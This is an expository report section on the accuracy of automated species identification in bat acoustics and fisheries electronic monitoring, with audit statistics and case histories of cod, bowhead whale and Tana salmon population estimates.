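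Identification programs agree more when the question is broader. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2019) compared three approved programs on recordings made at Fort Drum between 2003 and 2017. For individual files, their agreement scored 0.2 to 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By site and night, they agreed 40–90% of the time, and they gave similar results for how bat activity varied with the environment. As with camera traps, unreliable labels can still support conclusions about habitat, but they are not reliable enough for a decision about one endangered bat at one site.

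Two programs can also agree on a wrong identification. Roby and Jordan (2024) describe a pilot study in North Carolina in which two programs reported northern long-eared bats at every site, but surveyors with nets caught only one. Nets also miss bats, so the other reports may have been correct, but the programs' agreement was not enough to confirm them without independent evidence.

All the programs in these older comparisons have changed or lost their approval for use alone. Kaleidoscope Pro has gone from version 4.2.0 in the Fort Drum study to 5.7.0, and BCID from 2.7d to 2.8. EchoClass, which several of the comparisons included, is now only a "candidate" that surveyors may use alongside an approved program. The 40% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often current versions disagree.

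Programs still disagree, however. Perks, O'Connell and Goodenough (2026), in *Comparing automated species identification classifiers for acoustic bat data*, ran 44,156 recordings through Kaleidoscope Pro and two other programs, though not BatDetect2. The programs disagreed most in woodland and other complex habitats, and when at least one of them identified a *Myotis* species. The type of recorder also affected which other bats they disagreed on.

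One response is to use software to make less specific identifications. BSG-BATS, a European project described in Methods Blog's *Teaching Models to Listen to Bats* (2025), lets people assign a call to a group of similar-sounding species, which helps prevent overconfident errors. In Solick's test, Kaleidoscope Pro found 97% of *Myotis* recordings when identifying calls only to genus. That is accurate enough for a US surveyor to select recordings for an expert to examine, but the expert still has to decide whether the bat is an endangered Indiana bat or one of its relatives.

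## Counting fish in video from fishing boats

A trained person can recognise many fish on video, but paying someone to watch all of a fishing fleet's footage is expensive. Participants at a 2022 meeting of specialists called video review the largest ongoing cost of electronic monitoring, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Considerations for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Electronic Monitoring*. Some agencies cut the cost by having people review only a random sample of the footage. Developers are also testing AI that counts the fish or picks out clips for a person to watch. An agency can use a random sample to estimate the errors in footage that nobody watched, but it can't do this with a sample chosen by AI.

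### What the cameras record

On the US West Coast, electronic monitoring mainly measures discards, the fish that crews throw back. Dock staff check the weight of landed fish, but discards never reach the dock. Since 2011, the groundfish trawl fishery has divided its allowed catch into shares. A vessel's discards count against its share, so every trip needs monitoring. At first this required an observer, a biologist who sails with the crew. Camera trials began in 2015, and since 2024 vessels have been able to use cameras instead of an observer, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Electronic Monitoring Program Manual* (2024).

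The system combines video with GPS and sensors on the fishing gear. It records every haul and runs until the crew start to unload. The captain then sends the hard drive to a private company for a review that does not depend on AI. Reviewers use changes in speed and hydraulic pressure to find each haul, then watch the crew sort the catch and note the species, weight and fate of the discards.

Reviewers often have to judge weight by eye. If a pile of fish looks like it would fill seven round baskets, they record 560 pounds, at 80 pounds a basket. If the crew release part of a full net into the water, reviewers compare how full it was before and after. In one example from NOAA Fisheries, a net goes from 19 full sections of 3,000 pounds each to 17 sections that are three-quarters full, a discard of 18,750 pounds. A reviewer who judged those 17 sections to be 80% full would record a discard 2,550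 pounds smaller.

In Alaska's trawl programme, cameras are used mainly to check that crews keep their catch and report any discards, while observers at processing plants sample what the vessels deliver. All the programme's video reviewers were former observers, according to NOAA Fisheries (2023). NOAA Fisheries' *2026 Annual Deployment Plan* (2026) still assigns both observers and cameras in the region.

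### Full review and logbook audits

Reviewers on the West Coast watch every haul from vessels fishing for Pacific whiting, but as few as 10% of hauls from bottom trawlers and vessels that don't use trawls. The government pays for this review, when funds allow, at $100 per haul fished, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Electronic Monitoring (EM) Reimbursement Program* (2026). With full review, the video can supply the count. With partial review, it serves as an audit of the skipper's logbook, which works as follows:

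1. The skipper records the species and estimated weight of the discards and submits the logbook and the video.
2. The company checks that the logbook and the sensors show the same number of hauls.
3. NOAA Fisheries chooses hauls at random.
4. A reviewer estimates the discards in those hauls without seeing the skipper's estimates.
5. If the two sets of figures are close enough, the logbook counts against the vessel's quota. If they aren't, the video estimates do, and the company may have to review more hauls.

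Hiding the skipper's figures prevents the reviewer from simply agreeing with them, but the rules for comparing the two sets of figures also matter. In tests described in Pacific States Marine Fisheries Commission's *Logbook Auditing for EM Bottom Trawl and Pot Fisheries* (2019), a species passed automatically if the logbook figure was higher than the reviewer's. This rule guards against hidden discards but accepts exaggerated ones, which is less of a problem for enforcing a quota than for estimating how many fish died. The tests also treated all thornyheads as one group, because reviewers could not routinely tell the species apart on video.

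In the Northeast, vessels in the audit programme keep their cameras on for every groundfish trip. NOAA Fisheries chooses trips for review only after they have ended and the skipper has submitted a report, so crews can't know which trips reviewers will watch and behave better on those. In a letter to the regional fishery council, NOAA Fisheries (2024) set that year's review target at 35% of trips for existing vessels and 50% for new ones.

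The 35% figure came from an analysis of earlier trips. It was the lowest rate that kept the standard error, a measure of how much an estimate varies from one random sample to another, to 30% of the estimated discards. That limit is fairly loose, since the 95% interval for an estimate of 1,000 pounds would run from about 400 to 1,600 pounds.

NOAA Fisheries also uses the audits to correct reports from trips that nobody reviewed. Its *FY23 Audit Reviewer Guidance* describes a statistical model, the Delta Model, that adjusts each trip's reported discards for captains' over- and underestimates. The agency updates the model during the year as new audits come in.

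Reviewers make mistakes too. Alger (2023), in *AI and EM in U.S. Fisheries*, describes a second video review in the Northeast, where NOAA Fisheries checks the quality of the private companies' data. In 2024, the agency added a flatfish guide and a decision tree for identifying white hake to its instructions for reviewers, according to its *EM Reviewer Guidance Document*. On the West Coast, it also checks a portion of the companies' work, and may check more when a company, reviewer or vessel is new. Its staff there verify the first reviewer's notes rather than recreating them. This is quicker than an independent count, but a checker who can see the first answer may be more likely to accept it.

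### An AI system on a tuna boat

The conservation charity The Nature Conservancy and the AI company Tryolabs built a system that analyses video on board the fishing boat itself. The charity's *Monitoring Fishing Activity on the Edge* (2026) describes a trial on a boat fishing for tuna in the eastern tropical Pacific with longlines, which carry many baited hooks.

The software first finds the fish in each frame and identifies their species. It then links detections of the same fish across frames so that it counts each fish only once. A virtual line runs along the edge of the deck. A fish that crosses the line from the water and stays aboard counts as kept, and one that crosses back counts as discarded. Because crews release some fish without bringing them aboard, another program searches the day's data for fish that appeared at the waterline but never crossed the line.

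The developers had video of 191 hauls and labelled 29 of them, which contained about 1,100 fish. They kept six days of footage (about 90 hours) for testing and compared the system's results with those of expert reviewers.

| What happened to the fish | Share of real events missed | Share of reports that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 6% | 2% |
| Brought aboard, then discarded | 40% | 57% |
| Released in the water | 23% | 29% |

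The system is therefore much better at counting fish the crew kept than fish they discarded, but discards matter most to programmes like the West Coast's. The discard figures are uncertain because the test contained few discards.

Results also varied by species. The system found all the yellowfin tuna and dolphinfish that the crew kept, but it did much worse with swordfish and blue marlin, which resemble other billfish and were scarce in the training data. The test set contained only ten yellowfin tuna, eight dolphinfish and one blue marlin, so none of these results is reliable.

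Foam, blur and overlapping fish made identification harder. In early use, the software mistook boots, hoses and buoys for fish. The developers reduced these errors by training it on 14,524 more pictures without fish. A small shift in the camera can also cause miscounts by moving the deck's edge away from the virtual line, so another program checks the camera's position every 20 minutes.

The system did worse in daily use than the 6% miss rate suggests. On five days in 2025, The Nature Conservancy compared the system's total catch counts with the skipper's logbook and with expert review.

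| Date | Skipper's logbook | Expert reviewers | AI on the boat | AI run later on all the footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February | 29 | 45 | 18 | 33 |
| 17 February | 43 | 44 | 21 | 28 |
| 15 March | 27 | 28 | 16 | 20 |
| 17 March | 7 | 16 | 9 | 17 |
| 20 March | 10 | 11 | 5 | 13 |
| Total | 116 | 144 | 69 | 111 |

The AI on the boat counted fewer than half as many fish as the reviewers. Crews on smaller vessels often turn off power to the computer in the evening, and on these days 21–45% of the footage went unprocessed. The Nature Conservancy attributes most of the shortfall to this unprocessed footage. Running the AI on all the footage found 42 of the 75 missing fish, but the total was still 23% below the reviewers'. Discards, which the 6% figure doesn't cover, may account for part of the remaining gap.

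On 15 February, the reviewers found 16 more fish than the skipper had recorded, while the AI on the boat counted 11 fewer. Someone using the AI to check the logbook would have thought the skipper had over-reported the catch. Even with all the footage, the AI would have revealed only four of the 16 unrecorded fish.

The system sends a report ashore each day with a short clip of every fish it counted. A person then checks the clips, which takes minutes instead of the months a conventional review can take, according to Global Seafood Alliance. Palau planned to finish installing the system on its first tuna vessels in May 2026.

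Each report also contains a risk score to help staff choose which fishing to review more closely. The score rises if the AI's count differs from the logbook, if the AI detects an illegal species or if the vessel fishes in a protected area. Signs that the AI has missed fish, or that video is missing, raise it less, so that a technical fault alone doesn't make a crew look suspicious. This also makes the score less useful for finding where the AI has failed.

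Expert reviewers make mistakes too. In the test footage, they missed seven fish that the AI found. In *CatchMonitor*, French, Mackiewicz and colleagues (2026) allow for such mistakes when testing a system that counts discards on trawlers. They had several experts analyse the catch and used the differences between the experts as a benchmark for the AI. This is fairer than treating one person's count as the truth.

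### Finding salmon in pollock nets

Trawl nets are harder for AI because thousands of fish can pass the camera together. Crews in Alaska's pollock fishery also catch salmon by accident, so many use an excluder, an opening in the net that lets salmon swim out. Researchers test how well excluders work by putting a camera inside the net and watching for salmon. *Automated fish detection in videos to support commercial fishing sustainability and innovation* (Wilson, Lurbur and Yochum, 2025) describes AI trained to speed up this work. The AI is a research tool and does not produce the official salmon count.

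On average, the better of two models found 90% of the annotated salmon and pollock, with a mean average precision of 0.72. NOAA Fisheries' *Faster Analysis of Data to Evaluate Bycatch Reduction Efforts in Pollock Fishery* gives higher figures for the best version, 97% and 82% respectively, which match that version's results for pollock. For salmon, the same version found 88%, with an average precision of 0.78.

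The model generally performed worst when the net was crowded, or when krill filled the water and the view was also blocked or poorly lit. Only 0.7% of the training frames showed a crowded net. The training data contained no herring, and the model often mistook herring for salmon.

Wilson and colleagues then used the model to choose which parts of the video a person should watch. The program kept any stretch of two or more consecutive frames with a possible salmon. They tested it on three tows, the periods when a vessel pulls its net through the water.

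| Tow | Pollock caught per hour | Frames kept for review | Salmon appearances | Appearances missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 tonnes | 15% | 168 | 0 |
| 18 | 1.4 tonnes | 8% | 134 | 2 |
| 20 | 27.8 tonnes | 22% | 362 | 3 |

The program left out 85% of the frames and missed only five of 664 salmon appearances. More than three-quarters of the frames it kept contained no salmon, but a reviewer can discard those. An appearance counted as found if the program kept even one frame of it, so a reviewer could still overlook the fish. The researchers had used a fifth of the videos from these tows to tune the program, which makes the test less independent.

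The same salmon appears in many video frames, so a program must track each fish to avoid counting it more than once. In a follow-up paper, *Towards automated bycatch monitoring*, Lurbur, Wilson and Yochum (2026) tested programs that do this. The best scored 59.5 out of 100 on a measure that combines detection and tracking accuracy. Detection mistakes were the largest source of error, so better tracking alone would not produce a reliable count.

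### How a missed salmon can keep a fishery open

Salmon counts matter because managers can close the pollock fishery, by season and by sector of the fleet, when the catch of Chinook salmon reaches a limit. Suppose the limit is 1,000 Chinook and managers rely on AI that detects 90% of the Chinook caught. If the software misses a salmon hidden behind a dense mass of pollock, the reviewer receives no clip and the record for that haul shows no salmon. When the fleet has caught 1,080 Chinook, the recorded total is 972. Managers leave the fishery open because they think the fleet is 28 fish below the limit, when it is actually 80 over.

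Lower recall makes the delay longer. Rose (2021) reported that an earlier AI system at processing plants in Kodiak, Alaska, detected 73% of the salmon in pollock deliveries. A system with that recall and no false positives would not reach a count of 1,000 until the fleet had caught about 1,370 salmon. Sampling also magnifies each mistake. If reviewers check a tenth of the hauls and managers multiply the count by ten, every missed salmon lowers the estimated total by ten.

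False positives, such as herring counted as salmon, could close the fishery early and cost crews their income. Wilson and colleagues prefer false reports to missed salmon but want few of either.

Their model also can't tell Chinook from chum salmon. The seven tows that supplied its training clips caught 690 chum and only four Chinook, because the researchers filmed in summer. Chinook are more common in winter, when many are younger and smaller. A good result for "salmon" is therefore little evidence that the model detects Chinook well, and Chinook is the species whose limit can close the fishery.

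### Why checking selected clips is not enough

Like confirmation review of camera-trap pictures, checking only the clips that AI selects can't reveal what the AI missed. It can also make the total less accurate. Suppose a crew releases 100 fish in the water. At the tuna system's error rates, the AI would report about 108 fish, of which 77 would be real. A careful reviewer would reject the other 31, which would leave only correct records but change the total from 8% too high to 23% too low.

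The reviewer would have no sign that 23 fish were missing. If the AI later missed half the fish, perhaps because someone had moved the camera, the reviewer would have fewer clips to check. Those clips might all be correct, so the reviewer could mistake the failure for a day of poor fishing.

The pollock test could not fully measure this problem, because the researchers compared the program only with salmon that people had already found. When the researchers rechecked the records, they found seven salmon that the original reviewers had not recorded and could not find six that the reviewers had recorded. They corrected these errors, but poor visibility probably hid other salmon from the reviewers.

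The solution is to have people review a random sample of the footage the AI did not select. Suppose the AI leaves out 10,000 clips, and people watch 100 of them and find no salmon. If 3% of the unselected clips contained salmon, the chance of this result would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so up to about 300 of the clips could still contain salmon. Watching 1,000 clips and finding none would lower that figure to about 30.

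A programme could mix these clips with the selected ones so that reviewers don't expect them to be empty. It would also need to choose them without using the AI's risk score, because a day when the AI missed every illegal fish may look safe. The sample should also include footage the computer never processed.

### Correcting a total with a random audit

A random audit can also correct the total. Suppose AI counts 40,000 fish in 1,000 hauls. People then watch all the video from 50 hauls chosen at random and find an average of three more fish per haul than the AI did. The corrected total is:

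40,000 + (1,000 × 3) = 43,000

The average of three comes from only 50 hauls, so another random sample would give a slightly different answer. How different depends on how much the AI's error varies from haul to haul. If the standard deviation of the error is 10 fish, the standard error of the total is:

1,000 × 10/√50 ≈ 1,414

The 95% interval for the corrected total runs from about 40,200 to 45,800 (1.96 standard errors either side). The AI's original count falls just outside it.

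The AI's counts are still useful here, even though their total was wrong. If people ignored them and scaled up their own counts from the 50 hauls, the uncertainty would depend on how much the catch varied from haul to haul. With a standard deviation of 30 fish per haul, the interval would run from about 34,700 to 51,300 fish, three times as wide as the interval that uses the AI's counts.

Consistent errors are therefore easy to correct. If the AI missed three fish in every haul, a small audit would be enough to correct the total. If it missed none in most hauls and dozens in a few, the average error could be the same, but the audit would have to be much larger. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many audited hauls.

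The calculation assumes that the reviewers' counts are right. If reviewers also missed two fish per haul, the true total would be 45,000, and more audits of the same kind would only make the agency more certain of 43,000. A second, independent review of some hauls can reveal part of that error, but not fish that nobody could see.

Small audits also often miss rare species. If a protected species appears in one haul in 200, there is about a 78% chance that none of the 50 audited hauls contains it. A programme that needs to know about every such animal has to review all its hauls or use another source, such as observers at the dock.

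An average correction can be unfair to individual vessels. Adding three fish per haul to every account would penalise a crew whose camera gave a clear view and whose count was already right. Where vessels have their own quotas, the agency needs to audit each one enough to estimate its error separately. The Northeast programme helps with this by applying its review targets to each vessel.

### What crews know and how they can challenge a count

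Crews know things about a haul that a video reviewer can't see. If a crew member carries a fish out of the camera's view, the reviewer records its fate as unknown. NOAA Fisheries tells reviewers not to assume why a crew discarded a fish. A crew may put a net in the water just to clean or straighten it, and the reviewer has to distinguish this from fishing. When the number of hauls in the logbook doesn't match the sensor data, the company works with the skipper to resolve the difference.

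Observers can handle fish and take biological samples, which cameras can't. The West Coast programme therefore still sends observers on some vessels with cameras. In Alaska, observers at processing plants may have more chances to collect samples than those at sea, because they work on a safe and stable surface. But observers at sea can more easily link a sample to a particular haul.

The quality of the video depends partly on the crew. In the Northeast, crews must hold undersized groundfish under a camera before throwing them back. Careful handling can also benefit a vessel. NOAA Fisheries assumes by default that 90% of Pacific halibut discarded by West Coast bottom trawlers die. If reviewers can measure how long each halibut spends on deck, the agency can apply a rate specific to that vessel.

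Companies on the West Coast must send the vessel's owner and operator a feedback report within 60 days of receiving the hard drive. The report covers problems with cameras, catch handling and compliance, and may also note good work. The owner and operator are expected to respond. Sixty days is a long time to wait if a badly placed camera is spoiling the record of every trip. In the Northeast, new vessels had a higher review rate in 2023 partly to give their skippers more feedback, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Fishing Year 2023 Electronic Monitoring Program Video Footage Review Rates*.

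A skipper who disputes a count also needs the video to have been kept. Companies in the Northeast must keep it for 12 months after the year's catch figures become final. NOAA Fisheries (2025) told them in a letter that the figures for the 2024 fishing year became final on 1 July 2025, so they had to keep that year's footage until at least July 2026.

The tuna system's daily clips could help settle some disputes faster, because a skipper could point to a boot that the software had counted as a fish. Disputes about fish the AI missed require the full video, and the skipper's logbook can show reviewers where to look. On four of the five days in the tuna comparison, the logbook listed more fish than the AI on the boat had counted, and each time the expert reviewers found at least as many as the skipper had recorded.

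## Official counts and local knowledge: cod, bowhead whales and Tana salmon

A skipper who disputes an AI's catch count can ask someone to watch the video, but fishers and hunters who dispute the estimate of a whole population have no recording to check, because nobody has seen most of the animals. The three disputes in this section concern surveys, statistical models and human counts rather than AI, although one small salmon river has an automatic fish counter. They are useful here because two have known outcomes. Official estimates of cod off Newfoundland were much too high, and those of bowhead whales off Alaska were much too low. The dispute over salmon in the Tana, a river on the border of Norway and Finland, is still open.

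### How the northern cod model worked

Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. In the century before 1950, fishers caught about 250,000 tons a year, and most Newfoundlanders fished near the shore, where cod came to feed in summer. Foreign trawlers then began to catch cod offshore, where the fish gather to spawn. Catches peaked at 800,000 tons in 1968, and the stock then collapsed. In 1977, Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles, and its Department of Fisheries and Oceans set out to rebuild the stock. The department aimed to let boats catch about 20% of the fishable cod each year, according to an independent panel's report, *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990).

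To set a limit of 20%, the department needed to know how many cod there were. It used sequential population analysis, which works backwards from catches to reconstruct each year class, meaning all the cod born in one year. A common version of the calculation is:

N(this year) = N(next year) × e^M + C × e^(M/2)

N is the number of fish alive at the start of a year, C is the year's catch and M is the assumed rate of natural deaths. The equation adds the catch to the survivors and allows for fish that died of other causes.

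This method works well for past years. Suppose boats eventually catch 90 million cod from one year class. If another 10 million survive, the class began with 100 million fish, ignoring natural deaths. If 20 million survive, it began with 110 million, so doubling the guess about survivors changes the answer by only 10%.

The current year's stock is much harder to estimate, because most of the fish are still in the sea. If boats catch 20 million cod and the analyst thinks that was 20% of the stock, the estimate is 100 million. If boats really took 40%, the stock was 50 million. Later catches take about five years to correct such a mistake, according to a 1987 review quoted in Finlayson's *The Social Construction and Reconstruction of a Scientific Crisis* (1991), a sociology thesis that draws on interviews with the department's scientists.

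The scientists therefore needed other evidence about the current year. It came from research vessels, which trawled for cod each autumn, and from commercial trawlers, which recorded their catch rate, the amount of cod caught for a given amount of fishing. Murphy and Shelton (1997), in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance*, trace how each assessment used these two sources. In the early 1980s, the model relied mainly on the trawlers' catch rates. Later assessments used both sources, sometimes by running the model twice and averaging the results. The last two assessments before the fishery closed used only the research survey.

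### Why trawlers' catch rates stayed high

A catch rate is a good guide to the size of a stock only if halving the number of fish also halves the catch rate. In symbols, U = qN, where U is the catch rate, N is the number of fish, and q, the catchability, stays constant.

Skippers, however, go where the cod are rather than searching at random, and better equipment helps them find and catch more. Northern cod also became concentrated in a smaller area as their numbers fell, so trawlers that found them could still fill their nets. Murphy and Shelton, who worked for the department, think either explanation fits the data. In both cases, q rose as N fell, which hid the decline.

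The biologists Hutchings and Myers argued in 1994 that this problem was one of two main causes of overfishing between 1977 and 1991. In their analysis, the catch rate varied with roughly the square root of the stock. If the stock fell to a quarter of its size, the catch rate would fall only by half, and an analyst who assumed the two were proportional (U = qN) would estimate twice as many fish as there were. They noted that the trawler data suggested a threefold increase between 1978 and 1988, while the research surveys suggested little change.

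Murphy and Shelton reject the square-root relationship. They say it comes partly from joining the catch rates of foreign fleets before 1977 to those of the Canadian fleet afterwards, and partly from using raw catch rates, whereas the department adjusted the rates before putting them in its model. In their own analysis, a straight line fits the Canadian data reasonably well until about 1988. They also reject what they see as an accusation that scientists adjusted their conclusions to suit government policy. But they agree that catch rates rose from 1988 to 1990 while the stock was declining, and that this contributed to the overestimates. The disagreement is mainly about when the trawler data became misleading.

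The research surveys were misleading too. An unusually high survey result in 1986 inflated the next year's estimate. Later surveys showed large numbers of young cod born in 1986 and 1987, but these fish had largely disappeared from the surveys by 1993. Ignoring the trawler data would therefore not have been enough to prevent the error.

### What inshore fishers reported

From 1982, inshore fishers caught fewer and smaller cod while the offshore trawlers' catches rose. Many concluded that the whole stock was in danger and that the trawlers' quotas were too high. The department replied that the stock was growing and that changes in the ocean were probably keeping cod away from the shore. Either explanation could explain the poor inshore catches, so further poor catches could not settle the argument.

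In 1986, the Newfoundland Inshore Fisheries Association asked three biologists at Memorial University, Keats, Steele and Green, to review the official estimates. The department reconstructed past stocks every year, so the biologists could compare its first estimate for a given year with its later estimates for the same year, without a new survey. The table shows some of these figures in tonnes, as reproduced by Finlayson. The first figure for 1977 is calculated from the biologists' statement that the estimate had fallen to about 45% of its 1980 value.

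| Year of the stock | Early estimate, and when the department made it | Estimate made in 1986 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | About 857,000 (1980) | 386,000 | −55% |
| 1979 | 1,207,000 (1980) | 735,000 | −39% |
| 1981 | 1,368,000 (1982) | 824,000 | −40% |
| 1983 | 1,553,000 (1984) | 1,097,000 | −29% |

If the errors had been random, later revisions should have raised some estimates, but Finlayson found no northern cod estimate that the department had raised. Overestimating the stock leads to overfishing. If the true stock is 60% of the estimate, a quota meant to take 20% of the fish takes 33%.

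Even the 1986 estimates show the stock almost tripling between 1977 and 1983, and Murphy and Shelton's later figures show it growing by a factor of 1.6 between 1980 and 1985. Finlayson therefore goes too far in writing that the revisions don't support the department's claim that the stock was rebuilding. The biologists had shown that the stock was much smaller than the department thought, but not that it had been shrinking all along.

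The department dismissed their review as superficial because they had written it in four weeks, and as biased because an interested group had commissioned it. These were reasons to check the calculation, but they didn't show it was wrong. *Territorialization, the Mobilization of Bias and the Collapse of the Northern Cod* argues that the response to this first organised challenge contributed to later delays in dealing with the decline.

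In 1987, a federal task group of fisheries scientists from Canada, the United States and Britain repeated the analysis. They measured fishing pressure as a rate, F, which would kill a share of the fish equal to 1 − e^(−F) each year if fishing were the only cause of death. The department estimated F at 0.21 for 1986, or 19% of the stock, while the task group estimated it at 0.40, or 33%. In its summary, which was much milder than its data, the task group wrote that the department's estimates might have been "overly optimistic". The department then claimed in a publication that the stock had grown fivefold since 1976 and that nobody had questioned the credibility of its science.

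By late 1988, with two more years of data and a better model, the department's scientists were convinced that fishing had been at least twice as intense as planned since 1977. Their 1989 assessment lowered the stock estimate by about a third.

### How good was the fishers' evidence?

The inshore fishers were right that the official estimates were too high, but their catches were not a reliable guide to the stock. Jake Rice, who led the department's research on cod, told Finlayson that inshore catches had fallen sharply while the stock was growing and had since recovered. Shortly before the fishery closed, he expected the best inshore season in 20 years. Murphy and Shelton explain that few cod were born in 1976 and 1977, which led to poor inshore catches in the early 1980s. Many more were born between 1980 and 1982, and inshore catches improved when those fish were large enough to catch. If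 officials had used an index of inshore catches, they might therefore have seen signs of trouble in the early 1980s and been falsely reassured at the end of the decade.

Fishers' knowledge could also have improved such an index. Henry Lear, a department biologist who had grown up fishing with his father and grandfather, described moving lines into deeper or shallower water according to the previous day's wind, because the wind shifted the boundary between warm and cold water and the cod moved with it. He also said five badly placed gillnets could ruin the best fishing ground in a bay. Fewer fish per net could therefore result from fewer cod or less skilful fishing, just as a trawler's higher catch rate could result from more cod or better electronics.

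Lear valued this knowledge but didn't know how to express it in numbers. Other scientists were less interested. Edward Sandeman, a former director of the department's science branch in Newfoundland, told Finlayson that he thought inshore fishermen could contribute very little to estimating the stock. He also said the branch concentrated on offshore fish because inshore catches varied so much that a useful survey would have to cover the whole coast, which his staff could not do. That is a good reason to survey offshore, but it doesn't justify ignoring signs that the results might be wrong.

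Harris suggests that scientists might have treated the fishers' scepticism as a warning to look more closely at known weaknesses in the assessment. They could have done so without accepting the fishers' explanation. Like Keats and his colleagues, they could have checked whether their old estimates had proved accurate.

The Harris panel recommended cutting F from at least 0.45 to 0.30 immediately, and to 0.20 as soon as possible. But the panel also underestimated the danger, writing in February 1990 that there was no immediate threat to the stock's survival. The catch limit was still 190,000 tonnes in 1991. The government closed the fishery in July 1992, which put about 30,000 people out of work, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*. Researchers have since debated how far colder water and other natural changes added to the effects of overfishing, so the collapse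 doesn't show that fishers had identified every cause.

### Bowhead whales under the ice

In Alaska, by contrast, the official estimate of the bowhead whale population was too low. Iñupiat and Yupik communities have hunted bowheads for centuries. Commercial whalers had greatly reduced the population by the early 20th century, and in the 1970s estimates ranged from about 600 to 2,000. Native hunters were also striking more whales than before, some of which escaped wounded or died without being landed. In June 1977, the International Whaling Commission, which sets limits on whaling, voted to ban the hunt. If the estimates had been right, a ban would have been a reasonable precaution. After protests from the hunters, the Commission replaced it with a small quota for 1978 of 12 whales landed or 18 struck.

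Each spring, observers at the edge of the ice near Point Barrow counted the whales migrating along a lead, a channel of open water between sheets of ice. Iñupiat hunters said the count missed many whales. Some travelled under the ice when the lead was closed, since bowheads can push up through ice to breathe, and others passed too far offshore for the observers to see.

This claim was easier to test than the cod fishers' because the hunters had said where the missing whales were. The North Slope Borough, the local government for the area, took over the count in the early 1980s and worked with hunters to improve it. Researchers lowered underwater microphones through the ice and located whales by comparing when a call reached each one. They found whales beyond the observers' view and whales passing when the lead was closed. Aerial surveys also found whales offshore.

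The microphones could not count whales directly, since one whale may call many times and another not at all. Their main use was to estimate what share of the whales passed within sight. The corrected total is roughly:

Whales seen ÷ (share passing within sight × share of those that observers notice)

For example, if 70% of the whales pass within sight of observers, and the observers notice 60% of those, a count of 1,000 gives a total of 1,000 ÷ (0.7 × 0.6), or about 2,400.

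Later US government stock assessments put the population at about 4,800 in 1978, 6,900 in 1988, 10,500 in 2001 and 16,800 in 2011. The 1978 figure is uncertain, but it is the right one to compare with the estimates behind the ban, and it suggests there were two to eight times as many whales as scientists had thought. Using the 2011 figure would exaggerate the mistake, because the population was also growing by nearly 4% a year. Scientists learned from the hunters where to look, and used microphones and aircraft to estimate how many whales the original counts had missed.

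### Counting salmon in the Tana

The Tana is called the Teno in Finnish and the Deatnu in Northern Sámi, the language of many of the Indigenous people who live along it. The river and its tributaries have about 30 genetically distinct salmon populations. Norway and Finland agreed in 2017 to reduce fishing by 30%, and they have kept the salmon fishery largely closed since 2021. *Status of the Tana/Teno River salmon populations in 2025* (2026), a January report by the four scientists of the Tana/Teno Monitoring and Research Group, gives the scientific basis for the closure.

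The group compares the number of spawning fish with a spawning target, which is the number of eggs needed to produce as many young salmon as the river can support. The target for the main river's own population is about 41 million eggs, or about 22,200 kg of female salmon at 1,850 eggs per kilogram. The target for the whole river system is 52,105 kg, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 38,405 to 77,758 kg.

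To allow for this uncertainty, a computer picks one plausible value for the target and one for the spawning stock, compares them, and repeats this 10,000 times. The average ratio of stock to target gives the percentage of the target reached. The share of trials in which the stock exceeds the target is the probability that there were enough spawners. In 2025 the river system reached 54% of its target, and the probability of enough spawners was 0%. Managers want that probability to be at least 75% over four years.

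The estimate for 2025 was about 29,500 kg of spawning females. The true figure would have to be 30% higher to reach even the lowest plausible target. An undercount that large is possible in principle, but someone would need to show where the missing salmon were, as the bowhead hunters did for whales.

The target can also be wrong. When the group revised the target for one tributary, the Leavvajohka, in 2019, its results for earlier years changed too. Similarly, according to The Independent's *Politicizing science*, northern cod moved from the "critical" to the "cautious" category because the fisheries department had changed the boundary between them, not because there were more fish. The department then raised the catch limit from 18,000 to 38,000 tonnes.

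Most of the Tana counts are not fully automatic. Two sonar units detect fish in the main river about 55 km from the sea, and fences guide the fish towards them. Sonar measures a fish's length and direction but can't reliably identify its species. Scientists used to estimate the share of salmon partly from nearby catches. The closure ended that source, so they now use four underwater cameras and a statistical model. All four cameras are within view of the same sonar unit, so they could give a misleading result if a different mix of species passes the other unit.

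The cameras also showed that the sonar had missed some pink salmon, an invasive species, within their dense schools. Correcting for the missed fish raised the 2025 estimate from about 61,800 to about 68,900.

On the Ohcejohka (Utsjoki in Finnish), a tributary, eight video cameras have recorded salmon since 2002. A flood knocked them down in May 2025, and the scientists used earlier years' data to estimate how many salmon passed before the cameras were back in place on 12 June. The total for the year was 1,743 salmon, 43% below the long-term average. Snorkelers count the fish in several smaller rivers.

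Only the Gálddašjohka, a small tributary, has a system that automatically records each fish's species, size and direction. People check its results and correct obvious mistakes. The system counted 181 salmon in 2025, compared with about 15,800 in the main river, so software errors could have little effect on the overall assessment.

### The biologists' case for closing the fishery

The biologists mainly argue that people kept catching a large share of the salmon as fewer returned from the sea. The table compares the share people caught, both at sea and in the river, with the share they could have caught while still meeting the spawning target.

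| Year | Sustainable share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 65% | 67% |
| 2009 | 17% | 68% |
| 2014 | 43% | 65% |
| 2018 | 7% | 57% |
| 2020 | 0% | 57% |
| 2025 | 0% | 2% |

Falkegård and Erkinaro (2022), in *Tana/Teno salmon stock recovery and sustainable fisheries*, report that salmon in nearby rivers had recovered from a poor state in the 1990s and were meeting their targets while supporting high catches. If conditions at sea were the only problem, salmon in those rivers should have declined too.

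Fishing in the main river also makes weak populations difficult to protect. Salmon from several tributaries swim up it together, so nets catch fish from healthy populations along with fish whose home rivers have too few spawners. The group draws most attention to the main river and the three large headwater rivers, which account for 80.5% of the target for the whole system. In 2025, the headwater rivers reached only 23%, 31% and 40% of their own targets. Two other tributaries reached only 5% and 7%, but they make up much less of the total.

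The older figures are less certain than the recent ones. There was no sonar in the main river before 2018, so biologists estimated its spawning stock from catches:

Spawning stock = (catch ÷ exploitation rate − catch) × share of females

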